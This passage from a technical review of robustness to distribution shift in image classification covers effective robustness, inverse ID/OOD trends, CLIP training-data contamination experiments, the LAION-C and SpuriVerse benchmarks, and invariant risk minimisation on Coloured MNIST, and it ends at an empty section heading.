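If OOD accuracy rises along with ID accuracy anyway, a higher OOD score does not show that a model is better at coping with shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy one would predict for an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy:

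$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the trend among ordinary models. With the ImageNet line above as $\beta$, the prediction for ResNet-152 is 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. For PNASNet the prediction is 71.8% and the result was 72.2%, which gives 0.4 points. PNASNet is 5 points more accurate on the new images, but almost all of that comes from being a better classifier in general.

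A training method can therefore raise OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small, malicious changes to its input, and it fell almost exactly on the line. Pretraining on other data has mixed effects. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the usual line on CIFAR-10 and satellite images but a different one on wildlife photos. The best-known models above the line are CLIP and others trained on web-scale data.

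### Where the line breaks down

Camelyon17 has no such line. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. The differences remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not remove it. The line was also weak for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise added to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. (ImageNet-C applies similar corruptions to ImageNet.)

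A wide spread means that ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) claim that higher ID accuracy can even go with lower OOD accuracy. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17, which differed only in their random seed, and froze them. For each network they trained 100 new linear readouts, using ten more seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, readouts with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. However, ID accuracy varied so little that some of these trends are visible only in enlarged plots.

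To get a wider range, they also trained readouts in groups of 24 with a penalty for depending on the same parts of the representation. This made the pattern much clearer. ID and OOD accuracy rose together up to a point, after which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

OOD accuracy differed between readouts of the same network, even though they all used the same representation, so part of the poor accuracy at the new hospital was a readout failure. But OOD accuracy also differed between the ten frozen networks, even though their ID accuracies were similar, so the representations were not equally good.

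Earlier studies may have missed inverse trends because of the models they included. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary readouts trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line instead of downward trends, as a large earlier study had reported. The common practice of choosing models by their ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards any model with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

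They found inverse trends to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where an inverse trend is unsurprising because the backgrounds were planted. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 isn't inherent in the task, because methods that build in extra knowledge about tissue slides have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy from their experiment.

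### When the average improves and a subgroup gets worse

A straight line for a whole test set can coexist with a part of it where better models do worse. Suppose model B has higher ID accuracy than model A, and the two have these OOD accuracies:

| OOD images | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All others | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Whole test set | 100% | 58% | 66% |

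Model B's overall score is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 75 = 66%, eight points higher than model A's. Someone who saw only the last row would choose model B, even if all their images belonged to the subgroup.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subgroups with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. The method then gives every example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, which says how far the example belongs to the subgroup, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

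$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both in probits. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen $S$. Together, they make the method search for the $S$ examples on which models with low ID accuracy do best relative to models with high ID accuracy.

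The paper's strongest case is a task in which a network decides whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays, and the OOD images were 71,433 scans from a fifth. Across all of these scans, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a selected 55,000 of them, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. The paper's detailed results give a weaker −0.46 for a selection of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. They also give −0.83 for 50,000 scans and −0.02 for 60,000, so the result depends heavily on how many scans are selected. Other datasets have much smaller subgroups of this kind. In one that tests networks on sketches, the largest had 250 of 3,929 images.

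The Camelyon17 results again depend heavily on which models are included. Across 944 models, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 for one of the two held-out hospitals, where Miller and colleagues had seen no clear trend. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.48. Including some very weak models can produce a high correlation even if ID accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among the good ones.

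### Does selecting for a negative correlation manufacture one?

An algorithm that searches thousands of images for a negative correlation will probably find one among the models used in the search, if only because weak models sometimes guess right. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to tune the method and 20% to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed negative in the held-out models. Since new models would not repeat the lucky guesses of the old ones, it must reflect something the models have in common. Many of the held-out models were closely related to those used for selection, so the researchers also tried a split in which the groups shared no architecture families. This changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion.

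They compared the selected images with two controls. Random selections of 55,000 scans had a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the full set. The other control used the images that the most models got wrong, to check whether the selected images were simply hard. Their summary gives a correlation near zero on these hardest images, but in the detailed X-ray results it varies with the number of scans selected. It was exactly zero for up to 1,000 scans, probably because no model got any of them right, which left nothing to correlate. It then fell to −0.44 at 7,500 scans and rose to 0.84 at 55,000. Difficulty might therefore explain part of the negative correlation in smaller selections, though not in the largest.

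Another possible artefact is that models with higher ID accuracy might label more scans abnormal, so a selection of mostly normal scans would lower their accuracy. This is unlikely, because 39% of the selected 55,000 scans were normal, compared with 38% of the full set. The share in the selection could have been from about 19% to 49%.

These checks suggest that the trend on the selected images is real, in that new models repeat it, but they do not show that spurious features cause it, or even that it is related to distribution shift. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, tracked individual images across models of increasing accuracy and found many that better models are more likely to get wrong, including in ordinary ID test data. In one example, a photo labeled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Weaker models answer "Dalmatian", while only the more accurate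 ones detect the ball, which leads them to a different answer. A wrong label would have the same effect, because better models are less likely to match it.

Running the same search on ID images would help to settle this. If it found equally large subgroups there, the negative correlation could not be evidence about shift. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that classify images from text descriptions without training on these datasets. Among these models, higher ID accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected images, with a correlation of 0.94 on the X-rays. This is evidence against wrong labels as the main cause, because mislabelled images should have lowered the better models' scores here too. The researchers warn against taking the positive correlation as a sign that such models are robust, because both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training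 data.

A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy changes. If accuracy on a subgroup fell linearly from 70% to 69% as ID accuracy rose, the correlation would be −1, but the harm would be negligible. Kaplun and colleagues report the size of the change for CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 images from CINIC-10. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20 points, accuracy on these images fell by nearly 20. This is a large effect, but the set is small, and they selected its images to show a negative trend.

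So selection determines how strong the correlation looks and how large the subgroup appears, but it does not create the trend. The X-ray result is good evidence that the overall correlation can be strong even when a better ID score brings no improvement for many patients. It is weaker evidence that a hidden shortcut is the cause.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

Accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, seems to contradict the idea that networks rely on spurious features. The models that exploit such features best might be expected to have high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern appears because most test sets do not change the spurious correlations in a way that would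 harm these models. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Their audit found that most leading OOD datasets still have the line and are therefore unsuited to testing for this reliance.

In the cow and camel example, the grass rule beats the shape rule in training, 95% to 90%. If the background matches the animal in 92% of the test photos, the grass rule is still ahead, 92% to 90%. It is then more accurate both ID and OOD, even though it uses only the background. The shape rule is more accurate only when fewer than 90% of backgrounds match.

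Coloured MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which colour partly predicts the label, shows the same thing with trained models. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a standard version with three domains. Colour correlates strongly with the label in two of them (+90% and +80%), and the correlation is reversed in the third (−90%). Models did well in the first two and badly in the third, so a benchmark with only positive correlations would not have revealed the problem. Adding a domain at +70% did not close the gap, but adding one at −80% nearly did, because the models could then learn from data with the reversed correlation.

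The argument explains why models that rely on spurious features can fall on a line, but it does not show that the models on a given line do rely on them. A line would also appear if the models used core features and the new images were merely harder, as in the model that gives each image a single difficulty. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a test set in which the suspected correlation changes enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlation without anyone planting a cue.

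The right test set also depends on what someone wants to know. A developer who expects 92% of backgrounds to match in future photos would be right to choose the grass rule, and a benchmark that reversed the backgrounds would mislead them. A collection of only the datasets where the line disappears would make a good stress test, but, like WILDS, it could not be used to estimate how often the harm occurs.

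## Experiments on training data: whether web-scale training makes vision models robust

The web-scale data used to train CLIP and similar models include many kinds of images that ImageNet mostly lacks, such as drawings. A high score on drawings could therefore mean that a network can handle styles it wasn't trained on, or just that it was trained on drawings. To find out which, researchers change the training data and retrain the network.

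### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a representation $u$, and another, the text encoder, turns a text into a representation $v$ of the same length. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's 2021 announcement of the model, describes the training task. Given an image, CLIP must pick out the text that belongs to it from 32,768 randomly chosen texts. It gives text $j$ the probability

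$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_i\cdot v_k/\tau}},$$

where $i$ is the image and $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is larger the more closely the two representations point in the same direction. Training therefore pulls matching images and texts together and pushes the others apart, which is why researchers call the loss contrastive.

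CLIP can then classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. To tell dogs from cats, one gives the text encoder "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the text whose representation better matches that of the image. The two text representations act as the weights of a linear readout, so the readout is built from the class names rather than a labelled training set.

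CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. OpenAI also reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between benchmark scores and performance on harder images. CLIP did especially well on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of those classes. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report that one version of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet, 42.3% on the sketches and 69.2% on the renditions. Based on the trend among models trained on ImageNet, they would expect even a model that scores 68% on ImageNet to score only about 14% on the sketches.

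Part of CLIP's advantage comes from the readout. When OpenAI fitted a new linear readout to CLIP's representation using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. The representation was the same, so the new readout must have gained from patterns that hold in ImageNet but not elsewhere. CLIP also read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, against 99.75% for people, which OpenAI's announcement gave as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover.

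### The data explain the gain

CLIP's training differed from ordinary ImageNet training in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts): the number of training images, the kinds of images, the text used in training, the text used at test time and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images, since training on less data only moves a model along the usual line relating ID to OOD accuracy.

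To isolate the effect of text in training, they needed images with both labels and captions. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels of the same photos. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. These models were weak, so the comparison may not hold for much stronger ones. Trained on captions alone, CLIP reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches.

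Another experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues started with a network that had been trained on these images, without the captions, to match two altered copies of the same image. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Nearly all of CLIP's robustness could therefore be achieved without a language model.

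Changing the wording of the class descriptions raised effective robustness only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect, because random guesses are equally bad on every test set and so shrink the gap between test sets. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone brought little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kinds of images in the training data. On this view, text helps indirectly, because captioned images do not need consistent labels, so a varied collection is easier to assemble.

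The experiments are good evidence about which factors matter little for robustness, but "the training data" is a broad explanation that covers at least two possibilities. Varied photos might teach a network features that also work on sketches, or the training images collected from the web might already include sketches.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested a narrow version of the second possibility in 2023, using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with text. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had an almost identical image in LAION and 35% of those that had no similar image. This correlation does not prove that the copies helped, because common objects may be both easier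 to recognise and drawn more often.

They therefore removed images and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by how closely two images' CLIP representations point in the same direction.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

After this, the web data contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet did. The starting set had about 201 million images, drawn from ImageNet's training set and a copy of LAION with its internal duplicates removed. Deleting 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%, and deleting 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered its accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches was still about 30 points above the expected 14%, so near-copies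 explained only a small part of its advantage. The researchers attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

But the deletions left most drawings in place. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs and keeps sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this. They did not try to remove the whole style because it was unclear which images belonged to it. A tattoo, for instance, might or might not count as a sketch.

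### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues took up that task the following year in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), which distinguishes two ways in which training data can compromise a test. In sample contamination, the training set contains the test images or near-copies of them. In domain contamination, it contains other images from the same domain, such as sketches of different objects. The 2023 experiment had corrected only for sample contamination, and at least 6.4% of the images it left in the training set were renditions.

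To remove the rest, the researchers needed a domain classifier, a network that recognises an image's style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets by hand. They classed images with detailed, realistic textures as natural, those with flat or simplified textures as renditions, and mixed or unclear cases as ambiguous. They used 13,000 of the LAION images to train classifiers built on CLIP and the other 6,000 to check the classifiers.

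They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions, and made both so strict that 98% of the images selected from a validation set belonged to the right class. This meant discarding most of the roughly 200 million LAION images, including many ordinary photos, which left 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). Even at 98%, about a million images in LAION-Natural would not be natural, so CLIP's accuracy without any renditions could be even lower. They also cleaned the test sets, because ImageNet-R and several others contained images of the wrong style.

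They trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

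A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on random web images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The best control is the second row, where adding renditions back restored the score, so the loss did not come from keeping only the most clearly natural photos. The proportion of accuracy lost was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

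This is consistent with the 2023 result. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen one in training, but it benefits greatly from training on sketches of other subjects. It may learn from photos what dogs look like, learn from other drawings how drawings relate to photos, and then combine the two. The 2023 paper raised this possibility but left it open.

It also doesn't show that web-scale training brings no robustness. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and a set of photos chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on all kinds of web images. But those test sets consist of photos, and nobody removed photos with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the training data, so domain contamination might explain some of this robustness too.

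All these scores come from a readout based on class names. The low score on renditions could mean that the representation fails to separate drawn dogs from drawn cats, or that it separates them but the class names don't match that separation. Training a new probe on renditions could help distinguish these two explanations.

### Mixing photos and drawings

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to differently sized sets of natural images, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This suggests that photos taught the network something useful about drawings, and that a relatively small number of drawings made it usable. The result resembles a readout failure, but training could change the whole network, so the experiment cannot show which part improved.

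Adding a few renditions still improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photos. For a training set of fixed size, a mixture of the two gave the best overall accuracy. The paper gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the main text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 in the caption of the accompanying graph.

Developers who want a model that can recognise drawings have good reason to include some in the training data. When 13 million renditions replaced photos, performance on natural images fell by less than a point. However, once a model has trained on drawings, developers can no longer use them to test how well it copes with an unfamiliar style.

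### Why ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar images

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, has the same problem. It applies artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts, to ImageNet's validation photos at five levels of intensity. These corruptions were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photos, and ImageNet-C became the standard test of robustness to damaged images.

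Some web images are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar images. ImageNet-C is still a reasonable check of whether a model can handle blur, but it is no longer good evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar corruptions.

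### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five levels of intensity to 273 photos from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 images. They tested 58 models, and the newest they name are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024.

For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. Guessing would score about 6%. The last two columns show one large CLIP-based model before and after the researchers trained it on the distortions.

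| Distortion | What it does to the photo | Best model | Best person | CLIP-based model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short, bent lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions and colour channels sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
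| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, stars and squares | 81.0% | 40.4% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photos | 53.4% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best person on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and people overall averaged 47.0%. People kept a clear lead only on mosaics. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, so networks have improved a lot since those in the texture experiments. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%.

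For each distortion, the "best person" is the best of only about six people, because each participant saw two of the six distortions. The time limits may also have held people back. The models do not seem to solve the task as people do, since their mistakes overlapped only moderately with people's. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use what remains of the background, which would mean that these models can beat people on unfamiliar images partly by relying on a spurious feature.

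The last two columns come from a test of whether the distorted photos still contained enough information to classify. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means training an existing network further, on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training photos. Its accuracy rose on every distortion, while its accuracy on undistorted photos hardly changed (99.8% before, 99.2% after). The information was therefore in the images, although the test does not show whether it was already in the network's representation. (For shapes and stickers, the paper's breakdown by intensity does not match the starting averages in the table.)

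In the same test, exposure to the vertical-lines distortion raised the score on it by 42 points. A developer who trained on LAION-C could therefore score very well without making a model any better at handling new kinds of damage. Li and colleagues ask that nobody train on LAION-C except in analyses like this one.

### Reconciling LAION-C with the contamination result

The models that did well on LAION-C had probably never seen its distortions, whereas CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it had not seen that style. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. LAION-C uses distorted versions of ordinary photos and has 16 broad classes, while the rendition tests use images that were never photos and have hundreds of classes.

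The models also differ in size. The contamination study used a small version of CLIP trained on at most 57 million images. On LAION-C, a small CLIP-based model of the same general design averaged 36.4%, and a much larger one, also trained on LAION images, averaged 57.3%. Larger models might generalise better to renditions too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not train larger models without renditions, but they expect their result to hold at larger scales because the proportion lost stayed constant as they added data and earlier work had found that architecture made little difference to effective robustness.

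It is also hard to show that LAION-C is really unfamiliar. Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. They easily found LAION images like those in ImageNet-C, models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and LAION-C is further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40) on a standard measure of distance between image collections. The lower scores are weak evidence, since an image that is 90% covered would be hard even if the covering were familiar. The distance measure is better evidence, but it depends on how a CLIP model represents the images.

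The two results are compatible if web-scale training gives large models some real ability to handle new distortions of photos, but their scores on drawings depend heavily on having trained on drawings. LAION-C does not show that web data produced this ability, because the best and worst models on it differ in size, architecture and training method as well as data.

### SpuriVerse

The distortions in LAION-C mostly remove information, so they reveal little about whether a model follows misleading cues in a clear, ordinary picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests this by asking large vision-language models questions about images. To build the benchmark, the researchers started from 55,911 multiple-choice questions in existing benchmarks:

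1. They collected the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong.
2. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and people confirmed 194 of them.
3. For each of these, an image generator produced ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. If the question was whether the weather was sunny, for example, the spurious feature might be an umbrella.
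4. The researchers kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 spurious patterns. For each one, the benchmark contains the original image and the ten generated images that include the feature. The table shows some of the 15 models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Released | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
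|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2024 | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2025 | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 2025 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original images, largely because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, although the researchers also selected those patterns because they harmed at least one model's performance. The benchmark also does not show how often such errors happen. The 124 confirmed cases are about 0.2% of the initial questions, but the procedure could have missed others.

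Some of the errors may be readout failures in a broad sense, where the model encodes the right answer but something else determines its output. When GPT-4o was asked to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, with no change to its weights. But the original images are a set of the model's own errors, so merely abandoning its first answer would also improve its accuracy. The rise on the generated images, from 42.9% to 58.1%, is more persuasive. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning about spurious features helped less.

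The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy on the original images of the unseen patterns and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
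| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen patterns but lowered it by 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. The researchers conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking past the dominant cue, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had been relying on shortcuts to answer them. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer because the conspicuous cue always suggests a wrong one in the fine-tuning data. This would help on SpuriVerse and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

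Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data removed about half of the drop in accuracy on those questions and kept most of the gain. This suggests that the models learned more than a blanket rule against obvious answers, since such a rule would apply equally to both kinds of question. But accuracy on ordinary questions remained 7 to 9 points below its starting level. A fairer test of the supposed skill would use the generated pictures without the spurious feature, because they show similar scenes and are paired with the same questions.

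## Comparative trials of training methods meant to improve robustness

In the LAION and SpuriVerse experiments, researchers changed what a model learned by changing its training data. Other methods keep the data and change how the network learns from them. Some add a penalty to the loss, some give more weight to groups of examples with high loss, and some limit how far a pretrained network moves from its starting point. In a fair comparison, the new method and ERM get the same architecture, the same amount of tuning and the same rule for choosing settings. Under these conditions, several methods that looked much better than ERM in the papers that introduced them lose most of their advantage.

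### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, requires training data from several environments, such as cow and camel photos from two countries. The developer has to know which environment each example came from. IRM then looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single readout $w$ is the best possible one in every environment:

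$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If cows stand on grass in 90% of one country's photos and 80% of the other's, the best weight on grass differs between the countries. A representation that includes the grass therefore violates the constraint.

Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean finding the best readout for every environment each time the representation changes. In practice, IRM treats the network's whole output as $\Phi$, multiplies it by a dummy readout $w=1$, and adds a penalty:

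$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative is zero if the network's scores are already on the best scale for that environment. The penalty is positive if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss there. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST. They labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that identified every digit correctly would predict only 75% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

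Colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments, so a network that used only colour would have the lowest loss with log-odds of ±1.73. Those scores are too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. The derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A network that used only shape would give log-odds of ±1.10 in both environments and have no penalty. Its total loss is higher, 1.12 against 0.85, so colour gives the lower ERM objective, but shape gives the lower IRM objective once $\lambda$ is above about 20.

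| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about 6 points of a network given no colour information, but this large success depended on the settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a random search over 50 combinations and included a penalty weight of about 91,000, which took effect after 190 steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reports that the original version worked only if the penalty rose roughly between steps 200 and 300. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, made the results much more consistent.

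IRM also needs the relationship between the spurious feature and the label to differ between environments. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ERM on another set of coloured digits, which had two colours per label. In one version, the two colours appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. If the labels had no colours in common, colour predicted the label perfectly in both environments, so the penalty could not have discouraged the model from relying on it.

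### Spurious features that pass the IRM test

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with core features and "environmental" features, which predict the label better in some environments than in others. Both kinds of feature are normally distributed, and the network receives a mixture of them, with unlimited data from each environment. When the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best rule based on core features alone if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some rule that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the best core-only rule.

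Two environments and two environmental features are enough to show the problem. Suppose photos of cows tend to have positive values for grass and blue sky, and photos of camels tend to have the corresponding negative values. Each feature has independent noise with a variance of 1. The table gives the average values for cows.

| Country | Grass | Sky | Sum divided by $\sqrt2$ | Accuracy using the sum |
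|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 92% |
| B (training) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 92% |
| C (new) | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 8% |

Grass is a stronger cue in country A and sky in country B, so IRM would penalise a network that used either one alone. But the sum of the two cues is equally informative in both countries and has the same best readout, so IRM treats it as invariant, and adding it to the core features lowers the loss. In country C, the sum predicts the wrong animal. A third training country in which the two averages did not add up to 2 would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

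Coloured MNIST has one planted spurious feature and two training environments, so IRM should succeed on it. Ordinary photos probably have many more varying features than a developer has training environments.

The result for non-linear mixtures is less favourable to IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues built a network that relies on the core features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal rule on as few as 3 in 100 trillion training inputs, so its penalty is almost zero. In an environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs, and if the correlations reverse, it is nearly always wrong. The proof shows that the IRM objective cannot exclude such a network, but not that gradient descent would find it. On Coloured MNIST, training evidently found a better one.

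### Training for the worst group

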